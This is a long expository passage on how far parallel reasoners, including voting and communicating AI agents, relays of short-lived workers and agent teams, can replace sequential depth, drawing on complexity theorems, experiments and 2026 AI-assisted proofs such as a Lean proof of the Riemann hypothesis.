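| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
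| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Written reasoning helped a lot in mathematics and hardly at all on questions that mainly test knowledge. Kurtulush had predicted that it might lower accuracy on the knowledge tests, but it didn't. In programming, it hurt the smallest model and helped the other two. The programming comparison is less clear because a program written line by line can itself serve as a chain of intermediate steps.

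Kurtulush explains the pattern by assigning each test to a complexity class, with the mathematics tests as P-complete and the knowledge tests in TC0. These labels are doubtful. When another language model classified individual questions by the type of computation they required, its agreement with Kurtulush's labels was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The planned level was 0.7. The theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that inspired the study also does not apply to prompts this short. For the smallest model, it guarantees failure only on prompts longer than about 10<sup>10<sup>34</sup></sup> tokens.

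The number of steps within each question is more informative. Kurtulush found that direct answers became less accurate as questions required more dependent steps, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed about the same. GSM8K problems need only two to eight steps, and the models have 28 to 64 layers. As in Vompa and Tammet's deduction experiments, models without written reasoning fail on problems that require far fewer steps than the models have layers.

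## Groups of reasoners that vote, exchange messages or hand on notes

With enough hardware, running many copies of a language model takes no longer than running one. When a single copy is too shallow for a problem, the simplest way to use many is to let each one work alone and take the most common answer. This adds very little depth, because votes are easy to count in parallel.

### Voting

Suppose a group has a polynomial number of voters, such as n³ for an input of n bits, and each voter is a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. If we connect all their outputs to one majority gate, the group becomes a single threshold circuit of polynomial size with one extra layer, so it can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a polynomial number of transformers that each vote after a single pass cannot track five cups through arbitrarily long lists of shuffles.

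Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so copies of the same model can disagree. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved that this randomness doesn't remove the limit, even if each voter may write a fixed number of tokens first. In their task, a point in a network is connected to exactly one of two targets, and the voters must say which. If TC0 doesn't contain all of L, then for every such voting scheme there are arbitrarily large networks on which the majority is barely more likely to be right than a coin toss. A single transformer that writes a long enough chain of thought can always find the right target.

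Voting can only amplify an advantage over guessing the voters already have. If each voter is right 51% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 10,000 voters is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 50.0001% of the time, the same reliability takes about a trillion voters. As the hardest networks grow, a single voter's advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of their size, so no polynomial number of voters is enough.

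Exponentially many shallow reasoners can replace a deep one. For a question about n bits, each of 2<sup>n</sup> reasoners can store the answer for one possible input. The one whose input matches gives its answer, and the others abstain. This takes the same small number of steps for every question, however long it would take to work out the answer. But as with the look-up tables described earlier, the number of reasoners soon becomes infeasible as n grows, and somebody has to work out all the answers in advance. Theorists believe that no polynomial number of shallow reasoners can replace a deep one.

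In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on voting without relying on any unproved assumption. Their voters are transformers whose attention heads each copy from a single position, and each voter writes about log n tokens. Computing the parity of n bits without error requires a number of these voters exponential in n<sup>c</sup>, where c depends on the number of layers and heads.

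This bound is of little use for groups of practical size. The proof converts each voter into a circuit of AND and OR gates, and c is 1/(4d) for a circuit with d layers. With ten layers and a million bits, n<sup>c</sup> is only about 1.4. Real transformers can also average over many positions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### One long chain or many short ones

Voters can also write longer chains of thought, so a fixed budget forces a choice between longer chains and more of them. Mirtaheri and colleagues studied this choice on networks in which two routes lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. Their solver looks up the neighbours of one point at a time, and only of points it has already found. Because the two routes look the same before it explores them, it often takes the longer one.

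Suppose there are 1,000 junctions and the shorter route between neighbouring junctions takes 10 steps, so the shortest path takes 10,000 steps. According to the theorem, a solver limited to 12,000 steps has an advantage over guessing of at most about 1 in 10<sup>13</sup>. A majority vote would need more than 10<sup>24</sup> such solvers to be right two-thirds of the time. A single solver with 24,000 steps is almost certain to succeed.

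The theorem is about this solver, and Mirtaheri and colleagues have only indirect evidence that transformers search in the same way. A transformer with enough layers could in principle look many steps ahead by joining links in pairs.

In their experiments, small transformers behaved much like the solver. The researchers trained four-layer models on networks with short and long routes and dead ends. Some models learned to write out a full search, including wrong turns, and others learned to write only the shortest path. On the largest networks, the models that wrote out the search always found the target with a valid record of how they got there, while the models trained on shortest paths did so 0.0% of the time.

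On these networks, a random search would follow the shortest path about once in 768 attempts, and the accuracy of the shortest-path models roughly matched that rate. At that rate, it would take about 1,770 samples to have a 90% chance that at least one is right, plus a way to recognise it. When the researchers divided the same total number of tokens in different ways for the searching model, fewer, longer chains always did better than more, shorter ones.

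Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar threshold. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, partly because they first described their general approach. Voting helped only once the chains were long enough. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that, beyond that point, drawing more samples was a better use of computation than making the chains even longer.

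Comparing token counts also favours long chains somewhat, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones and so takes more compute as the chain grows. Ten chains of 1,000 tokens run in parallel can also finish in about a tenth of the time that one chain of 10,000 takes.

Other experiments show that a longer chain isn't always better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares chains that the same model wrote for the same question. On mathematics tests, choosing the shortest chain instead of a random one raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all the tests, choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several problems from the 2024 AIME, accuracy first rose with the length of the chain and then fell.

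These results support running several chains at once and preferring those that finish early. They don't show that cutting a chain short would improve it, because a model may write more as a result of already failing. Preferring chains that finish early is consistent with the theory, which only requires a chain to be long enough for the problem.

### Rounds of messages

Voters who work alone each send one message, at the end. If they can read one another's messages and then continue, the group can carry out a deeper computation. When members of depth d exchange messages in r *rounds*, a result can pass through about r × d layers, so ten rounds among 96-layer models allow a computation about 960 layers deep.

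If communication is unlimited, such a group can evaluate any circuit by assigning one member to each gate. In each round, the members for one layer compute their outputs and send them to the next layer. A group of polynomial size therefore needs no more rounds than the circuit has layers. It can't do much better, since r rounds provide a depth of only about r × d. If NC and P differ, deduction from two-premise rules takes such a group more rounds than any fixed power of log n.

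In practice, messages take time to write and read, and each member may know something the others don't. Theorists study the effect of these conditions with a game called *pointer chasing*, which Yehudayoff (2016) credits to Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser. Alice and Bob each have a private list of 1,000 entries, each a number from 1 to 1,000. Alice looks up entry 1 in her list, Bob looks up the result in his, Alice looks up Bob's result in hers, and so on for k steps. They want to know whether the final number is odd.

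With two messages, Alice can send Bob her first number in 10 bits, and Bob can look it up and reply with one bit, for a total of 11 bits. If only Bob may send a message, and only one, he doesn't know which entry matters, so he has to tell Alice whether each entry is odd, which takes 1,000 bits. If he always used fewer bits, two lists with different patterns of odd and even entries would lead to the same message, and Alice would be wrong for one of those lists whenever her number pointed to an entry where they differ.

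For k steps and lists of n entries, k messages of about log n bits each are enough. Yang, Zhang and a colleague proved that with only k − 1 rounds, the players must exchange at least about n/k + k bits. With lists of a million entries and ten steps, the players can finish in ten rounds using about 200 bits, but in nine rounds they need on the order of 100,000.

This nearly matches a method in *Rounds in Communication Complexity Revisited* (Nisan and Wigderson, 1991). Alice can save a round by sending a random sample of her entries at the start, a few for every k entries in her list. The chain visits so many places that it probably reaches a sampled entry, and Bob can then continue from there without waiting for Alice.

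The problem is hard because the information is divided between two people whose communication is limited. If Bob sent Alice his whole list, one message would be enough. A large, well-connected group can also shorten the chain. *Clique Here* (2016) shows this for a chain of n tables held by n computers, where each computer can send every other computer a message about as long as one table entry in each round.

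The computers can combine tables in pairs. To pass on its table, a computer sends one entry to each of the n computers, and in the next round they forward the entries to the receiving computer. All the pairs can do this at once, so doubling the number of steps each table covers takes about two rounds. Combining a chain of 1,000 tables takes ten doublings, or about 20 rounds, and gives the result for every possible starting number. *Clique Here* reduces the number of rounds slightly, from order log n to order log n/log log n.

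### Dividing a long text among several models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to language models that each read a different part of a text. They call each model an *agent*. In each time step, an agent can write a token for itself or send one to others, and can receive at most one. Messages count as steps in both the team's work and its depth.

A single agent can always do each team member's steps in turn, so a team never reduces the total work by more than a constant factor. A team can reduce the depth, but only if the number of messages grows. If a task can be done with a fixed number of messages however many agents share the text, a single agent can do it in a fixed number of steps.

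The table shows their results for w agents and a text of length N.

| Task | Depth | Messages | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | constant | constant | about w |
| Tracking a state through N updates | about N/w + log w | about w | about N |
| Following k look-ups | about k | about k | at most about w × k |

To find one fact in a text, each agent searches its own part, and the agent that finds the fact reports it. Adding agents lets the team search a longer text in the same amount of time.

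For state tracking, the agents use the parallel method for finite automata. Each agent combines the updates in its own part of the input, and then neighbours combine their results in pairs. The resulting depth is close to the best possible for the kind of transformer that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied.

In a language model's version of pointer chasing, each look-up depends on the answer to the previous one. An example is finding the boss of the friend of George's teacher when each fact is in a different part of the text. A manager sends the first look-up to all the agents, one of them replies, and the manager uses the reply to send the next look-up. In the worst case, adding agents doesn't reduce the number of steps.

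The proof uses texts in which two agents hold all the relevant facts and the chain keeps switching between them. The agents have to exchange a number of bits proportional to k, and each message carries only one token, so the team needs at least about k/log(N + k) steps. The argument works only if each agent's part is large enough for two agents to hold the whole chain. If each agent instead held the full table for one look-up, and the tables were short, neighbours could combine them in pairs, as they do when tracking a state. The lower bound for look-ups therefore comes from limited communication and doesn't show that the task is inherently sequential.

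Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these methods with two Llama models, using fixed instructions about what each agent sends and to which agent. They compared each method with a vote among agents that had each read the whole text.

- When agents had to find a sentence in a long document, voting became less accurate as the document grew, while dividing the document kept accuracy steady. On short inputs, voting sometimes did better.
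- On parity, combining results in pairs was the most accurate method, especially for long strings. More messages generally meant less depth, up to the point where the models spent many tokens repeating their instructions.
- On chains of 4 to 20 look-ups, passing the question back and forth usually beat voting, and its advantage grew with the number of look-ups. With four look-ups, voting sometimes won.

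Dividing a task can make the final answer less reliable, because one mistake can change it. Suppose agents compute the parity of 1,000 bits by combining two at a time, and each of the 999 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time. According to Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' formula, the final answer is then wrong 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If three agents do each step and take a majority vote, and their errors are independent, the final error rate falls to about 0.3%.

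### Relays and trees of short-lived workers

Short-lived workers can complete a chain of steps too long for any one of them if each does a few steps and hands notes to the next. The notes must hold everything that later steps depend on. The relay takes at least as long as the steps themselves, plus the time to read and write the notes. If each worker has ten minutes and spends nine of them reading, the relay takes about ten times as long as one person who remembers everything.

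Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied a broader version of this idea called *factored cognition*. Its researchers asked whether people who each work for a few minutes can solve hard problems by splitting them into smaller questions that others can answer without knowing the original problem. The project grew out of Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification*, a proposal for training an AI system to imitate a person who can consult many copies of the current system. Short tasks suit this kind of training because it is much easier to collect examples of what people do in ten minutes than in ten years.

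In a tree of questions, each worker divides a question into two smaller ones, hands them to two other workers and combines their answers. A tree with 20 levels uses about a million workers. If the two smaller questions are always independent, workers on separate branches can work at the same time, and the tree finishes in about 40 turns, with one turn to divide and one to combine at each level. But if the second question always depends on the answer to the first, only one worker can be active at a time, and the tree is as slow as a relay of a million workers.

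In principle, short-lived workers can carry out any computation this way. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes how Derek Elkins built a simple programming language out of questions and answers. After people had worked through two small examples, software could evaluate every other program in the language by reusing their recorded actions. Dividing a problem into small questions is harder when nobody has a program to follow.

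Ought also tested trees with people. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of 7 to 10 participants worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so dividing the work added far more time than working in parallel saved. Ought thought participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, but considered the experiments too early to show whether factored cognition works.

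In a separate relay experiment, described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems for ten minutes each, passing on a shared document and their code. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in about 48 hours of total work. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

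The experiment doesn't fairly measure how much slower relays are. The volunteers spent an average of only 72 minutes on each problem, some of them might not have solved the problems alone, and most had little practice at working this way. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient.

According to the records, one participant sometimes received a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needed all ten minutes to read it. The same participant made the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody found in the time available.

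Errors build up when a model divides a problem into steps, because one wrong step spoils the answer. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports an early experiment in which GPT-3 evaluated arithmetic expressions nested one, two or three levels deep. Its accuracy was 66%, 39% and 17% when it worked in several steps, and 15%, 4% and 2% when it answered directly. Current models make far fewer mistakes in arithmetic, but a long chain still needs very reliable steps. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time.

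### Agent teams on practical tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on practical tasks. The researchers, most of them at Google, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same overall budget, so larger teams had fewer steps per member.

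The study tested four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without any voting or checking. Decentralised agents discussed the task with one another, and centralised agents worked under a coordinator. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

The table shows average scores on a financial research test and on PlanCraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft. Coordination overhead is an average across tasks, relative to a single agent.

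| Arrangement | Financial research | PlanCraft | Coordination overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | none |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% | 58% |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% | 263% |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% | 285% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 515% |

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could read company filings while another studied news and regulation and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to go through these sources one after another and often didn't explore them far enough.

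Kim and colleagues attribute the teams' losses on PlanCraft to the task's sequential steps, but a limit on depth can't explain them. If every step depends on the one before, a team can't finish sooner than one agent, but it can always match that agent's result by letting one member do all the work. The teams lost because they used their limited budget badly.

In one of the researchers' examples, a single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the item. In a centralised team of three, only one agent's work was necessary. The other two were assigned to research the recipe and to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

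On the other four tests, teams made less difference or did worse. The best team structure improved web research by 9% relative to a single agent and office tasks by 6%. All four kinds of team were slightly to moderately worse than a single agent at fixing software. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse, although there were large gains and losses on particular tasks.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out combinations, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. The two programming tests had just 20 problems each, the teams had at most four agents, and the agents used models from 2025 or earlier. The 45% threshold may therefore not apply to stronger models or better-organised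 teams.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines larger teams of agents that build applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens on average in teams of about eight. Larger teams used more tokens in total and also more per agent, because coordination took more tokens than dividing the work saved. Token use doesn't show which team finishes first or builds the best application.

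## Whether the theorems apply to real intellectual tasks

The theorems about depth concern precisely defined problems of unlimited size, while people and AI systems face particular tasks. Suppose someone argues that a million shallow reasoners can't do a certain task as fast as one deep reasoner, because P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution. Besides NC ≠ P, the argument needs five premises:

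1. The task contains an inherently sequential problem.
2. The cases that come up in practice are hard ones.
3. Only an exact answer will do.
4. The cases are large enough for growth rates to matter.
5. No other route leads to the same result.

If any of these is false, the task may still be hard to divide, but the theorems don't show it.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, the paper that contains the diffusion theorem, makes the strongest case that the theorems matter in practice. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in NC and inherently serial otherwise. They hypothesize that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. If so, AI systems can't master these problems in general without more sequential steps.

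A *cellular automaton* is a row of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In Rule 110, a cell is on at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all on. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Rule 90 looks just as simple but has a shortcut. A cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. After 1,024 steps, it is on if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was on at the start.

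The physical example is a computer made of billiard balls, which Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described in 1982. Balls bounce onto new paths only if two of them reach a crossing at the same moment, so the crossing works as an AND gate. With enough balls and walls, one can build any circuit, so predicting where the balls go is P-complete.

On a companion page, Liu and colleagues use a simpler example, five balls bouncing in a box, and argue that no one can skip ahead because each collision depends on earlier ones. The billiard-ball theorem doesn't cover this example, because its proof needs more balls for larger circuits. If positions and speeds have a fixed number of digits, five balls have a fixed number of possible states, so the problem is formally in NC1, like every finite automaton. A table of all the states would be far too large to use, but nobody has proved that there is no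 better shortcut.

In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on the five-ball case. Each model saw the first five frames of a simulated video and generated the rest. Models that generated all the frames together became less accurate as the videos got longer, and balls sometimes merged, swapped colours or passed through each other. Models that generated a few frames at a time, each group based on the ones before, stayed about equally accurate. With a single ball, whose path follows a simple formula, both methods did equally well at every length. Increasing the number of layers from 10 to 30 helped more than making a 30-layer model more than twice as wide.

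These results suggest that long chains of collisions are hard for models that generate everything at once. The single-ball videos are an imperfect comparison, because they also remove the need to keep several objects distinct. Videos of five balls that pass through one another would be a closer comparison.

Liu and colleagues' theorem about decisions concerns an artificial game. The player sees a circuit of AND and OR gates, its input, and a simple chain of gates that all output 1. The player commits to either the circuit or the chain, then selects gates from it. If every selected gate outputs 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest selected gate. Otherwise, it is zero. To choose well, the player needs a rough estimate of the depth of the deepest gate in the circuit that outputs 1. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating this depth even to within a constant factor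 is P-complete.

A fast parallel rule for playing the game well would provide such an estimate. For a circuit of a million gates, 21 copies of the rule could run at the same time, each with a chain of a different length (1, 2, 4 and so on up to about a million). The shortest chain that the rule chooses over the circuit would show roughly how deep the deepest gate that outputs 1 is. Therefore, if NC ≠ P, no fast parallel rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible reward, not even 1%. The theorem shows that some decisions are inherently sequential, but few real decisions resemble this game.

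The mathematical example is the weakest. In a school word problem, each quantity follows from earlier ones, and Liu and colleagues compare this to evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete. But if a problem only adds, subtracts and multiplies by numbers given in the text, its answer is a polynomial of low degree in those numbers. The method of Valiant and colleagues then gives a circuit with depth of order (log n)², however long the chain of steps. Long word problems can be P-complete if they repeatedly multiply computed quantities or choose between cases by comparing them, but the problems in GSM8K, the test Liu and colleagues discuss, have at most about eight steps.

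| Example | What theorists have proved | Is it inherently sequential? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | P-complete | Yes, if NC ≠ P |
| Any number of billiard balls | P-complete | Yes, if NC ≠ P |
| Five billiard balls | Nothing comparable | Argued by analogy, with some experimental support |
| The game with a circuit and a chain | Playing it well is as hard as a P-complete problem | Yes, if NC ≠ P |
| Making a simulated robot walk | Nothing comparable | Argued by analogy |
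| Unlimited word problems with unrestricted arithmetic | P-complete | Yes, if NC ≠ P |
| School mathematics tests | Nothing comparable | Argued by analogy |

The companion page says the general versions of these problems are proven to lie outside TC0. That claim also depends on an unproved assumption, because nobody has ruled out that TC0 equals P.

Liu and colleagues also cite experiments on practical tasks. In one, a network with 8 layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid better than a network with 4 layers of 4,096. In another, language models did better on mathematics tests with longer chains of thought than with majority voting on the same number of tokens. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report that each tenfold increase in the tokens an AI agent may write in sequence adds about the same amount to its overall success rate.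 They also find that the number of tokens an agent needs for a particular task varies little, which limits what many short attempts can achieve.

This is good evidence that current AI systems benefit from more sequential steps, but weak evidence that the tasks require them. The comparison covers only methods people have tried, and voting is a poor way to use many workers.

### Hard cases and typical cases

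Even if a task contains a P-complete problem, most of its cases may be easy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may cover most of the cases that occur in practice. Their example is Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people can fill in different blanks at the same time, but in a hard one, most blanks can't be filled in until other blanks have been.

Randomly chosen cases can be much easier than the worst case. Suppose we build a circuit of a million gates by connecting each gate to two earlier gates chosen at random. Each connection leads, on average, halfway back to the start, so even the longest path almost certainly has fewer than 100 gates. A parallel computer can evaluate such a circuit quickly, one layer at a time.

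For some problems, however, such as following five shuffled cups, typical cases are as hard as the worst. Given any list of shuffles, we can insert a random shuffle and then its reverse between each consecutive pair. If we merge each original shuffle with the inserted ones immediately before and after it, we get a new list that looks random but has the same overall effect. A method that was reliable on random lists could therefore solve every list. This argument works because every shuffle can be undone, which isn't true of a step of deduction.

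Time-lock puzzles are hard in typical cases, not just the worst case, because their designers made them that way, but most intellectual work isn't designed to be hard. The questions that remain open may still be unusually hard, since researchers have already solved the easy ones. However, these questions may need more work or a new idea rather than a longer chain of steps.

Occasional failures also matter more in some settings than in others. A navigation program that sometimes picks a slow route is still useful, but a method that fails on one case in a million may not be if an attacker can choose the cases.

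### Approximate answers

Sometimes a rough answer is enough, and it can need far fewer steps. Liu and colleagues give the example of air in a room. Predicting the position of every particle ten seconds from now seems to require following the collisions in order, but predicting temperature and pressure doesn't. They suggest changing the task when a rough answer is enough.

The same can be true in mathematics, where a computer can quickly establish that a number isn't prime, while finding its factors may be infeasible. For problems with long sequences of decisions, AI researchers sometimes count only the rewards within a fixed number of steps, which limits how far ahead the system has to calculate.

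An approximation can be as hard to compute as the exact answer. The circuit game is one example, and Maria Serna proved in 1991 that approximating linear programming is P-complete too. Asking a simpler question doesn't always help either. Determining whether a particular cell of Rule 110 is on after n steps is P-complete, even though the answer is only yes or no.

Proofs, programs and cryptographic keys most clearly need exact answers, because one wrong step can make the whole result worthless. The case for exactness is much weaker for forecasts, designs and most everyday decisions. In long physical predictions, such as those of colliding balls, small errors in the measured positions grow with each collision. After enough collisions the prediction is useless, however many steps the predictor can perform.

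### The size of the task

NC ≠ P is a claim about how the number of parallel rounds grows with input size, so it doesn't imply that any particular task takes even ten rounds. It would be true even if the hardest problems in P needed only n<sup>0.01</sup> rounds. For a million-bit input, that is about 1.15 rounds, ignoring constant factors, and n<sup>0.01</sup> wouldn't exceed log₂ n until n reached about 10<sup>300</sup>.

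The theorems also apply only to families of questions whose size can grow, such as finding proofs of up to n lines. They don't apply to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a circuit that always outputs the correct one-bit answer has almost no depth.

The best reply is that current methods do take many rounds at practical sizes. As far as anyone knows, evaluating an arbitrary thousand-layer circuit with a feasible number of workers takes about a thousand rounds. Some results also give explicit numbers. For example, iterating a random function 2<sup>40</sup> times provably takes 2<sup>40</sup> rounds, except with negligible probability. Nobody has a comparable bound for writing a program or designing an experiment.

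### Stored knowledge and new formulations

A reasoner who already knows the result of a long chain of steps doesn't need to repeat the steps. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces (leaving aside castling), including one where the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. They worked backwards from checkmate, which takes a long sequence of steps, and stored the results in a table. A program with that table can look up the best move at once.

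Theorems, textbooks and the parameters of a trained AI model all store the results of past computation. Liu and colleagues note that their theorem about decisions does not rule out a system that spends a long time learning a good rule through sequential computation, then compresses it into one that runs quickly.

Stored answers help only with cases prepared in advance. Each extra piece makes a table of solved chess positions more than a hundred times larger, so complete tables soon become infeasible. Theorists also expect that P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution even with a polynomial amount of stored information, a slightly stronger claim than NC ≠ P.

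General knowledge is more useful than a list of answers because it can apply to many problems. A mathematician who knows a theorem can use it in cases nobody has considered before. This makes it hard to say how many sequential steps a task takes for an expert. Someone starting from a textbook may need only a few steps to reach an answer that would take a lifetime to derive from first principles.

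A new formulation can also shorten the chain, as determinants did for bipartite matching and the factors of the modulus do for a time-lock puzzle. On their companion page, Liu and colleagues agree that much of machine learning consists of finding such shortcuts, but reply that whatever remains after using all of them is irreducible by definition. That is true, but it doesn't show how much remains. Until Chatterjee and colleagues found their method in June 2026, people could have counted bipartite matching without random choices as irreducible.

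### Guess and check

Parallel workers can also guess the result of a long computation and check it. Checking is easy if they have a complete record of the steps. In Ladner's construction, the record of a 1,000-step run is a grid of about a million squares, and each square depends on only three squares in the row above. A million workers can each check one square at the same time, then combine their results in 20 rounds. In a circuit whose gates can take any number of inputs, the whole check has constant depth.

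If these local checks all pass, the whole record is right. The top row is the given input. If every square in the second row follows from it, the second row is correct, and the same reasoning applies to each row below. No worker has to follow this chain from top to bottom. Diaz Chao and colleagues score their generated videos in a similar way. For each frame, they run a simulator forward from the balls' positions and speeds five frames earlier and compare the result with the model's frame.

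A correct record is hard to find because only one record passes all the checks for a given input. If it is b bits long, finding it by blind guessing takes up to 2<sup>b</sup> tries. For example, in a Rule 110 grid with ten rows of ten cells, where we know the top row and what lies beyond the edges, the other 90 cells can be on or off in about 10<sup>27</sup> ways. Trying all of them at once would save only a few rounds of updating ten cells.

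Instead of guessing the whole record at once, workers can split it into stretches and try every possible starting state for each, as with finite automata. This is feasible only if there are few possible states.

An informed guess can require far less computation than a blind one. In *speculative decoding*, for example, a small, fast language model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks all of them in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each guess with 80% probability and the small model guesses four tokens at a time, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one.

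Longer guesses add little, because one rejected token makes all the later ones useless. If each guessed token is right 80% of the time, the average can't exceed five tokens per pass, however many the small model guesses. Cutting the number of passes a thousandfold would require guesses that are right about 99.9% of the time. Guessing therefore works best when most steps are predictable.

### Checking and finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

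The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed, shows how different finding a proof can be from checking one. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, it runs to 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that computers can check. Lean uses a small trusted program to check each proof, and its chief architect, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it independently.

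Many processors can share the work of checking proofs. To check the proof of one theorem, a program needs the definitions and statements that the proof uses, but not the proofs of those statements, which other processors can check at the same time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker accepted all 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 parallel threads. Another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

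A proof is easy to check in parallel only if it records enough intermediate results. Five of the code's 175,187 modules were slower to check because their proofs left some steps for the checker to compute. They exceeded one checker's default limit but passed when Sutherland raised it.

People also had to check that the code proved the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this within about a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that its final theorem matched that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

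The work of understanding the proof is much harder to divide than the work of checking it. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to explain its ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

Blind guessing could not have found this proof, so Alpöge and Claude had to choose promising ideas. The exported file is 7.7 gigabytes compressed, or about 62 billion bits, and there are about 2<sup>62,000,000,000</sup> possible files of that length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge first combined two ideas in a simpler setting and found a similar situation for the full problem. Claude then supplied many of the most surprising steps. Alpöge's timeline runs from a related result by OpenAI on October 6 to the finished argument on November 16.

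Other attempts had failed, including one described by Anthropic in which an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and instead made progress on a related question. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

We can't infer the length of the shortest chain of steps to the proof from the contrast between six weeks and a few minutes. Writing the code may have taken much of the time. Anthropic reports that Claude needed 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, although mathematicians already had a proof. The search for ideas also took time, and many workers can try different ideas at once.

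Alpöge also expects others to simplify the proof massively, so its present length may be a poor guide to how many steps it requires. Finding a proof of up to n lines is as hard as any problem in NP, so it isn't in P unless P = NP. Liu and colleagues say the main obstacle for such problems is the enormous amount of work, not the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

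## How much of a research project has to happen in sequence

A research project also has a longest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call its *critical path*. No theorem gives the length of this path for real research, and the time a discovery took is a poor guide to it, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Projects in which many workers start at once provide better evidence. In 2026, two teams of AI agents solved well-known mathematical problems this way.

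### The cycle double cover conjecture

The *cycle double cover conjecture*, from the 1970s, is that a network of points and lines has a collection of loops that together cover each line exactly twice, provided that removing any single line never cuts one part of the network off from the rest. On a cube, the loops around the six faces do this, because each edge borders two faces. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the model proved the conjecture in just under an hour, with 64 agents working in parallel.

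OpenAI published its instructions to the model in *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. A root agent had to start other agents on very different approaches, without telling most of them which approach looked best. It kept a list of the ideas in use and moved agents away from crowded ones. If an approach got stuck on a missing step as hard as the conjecture, the root agent had to mark it as blocked. Agents could share ideas only after developing them separately, and some had to look for errors in every candidate proof. The root agent then combined the results and launched another round.

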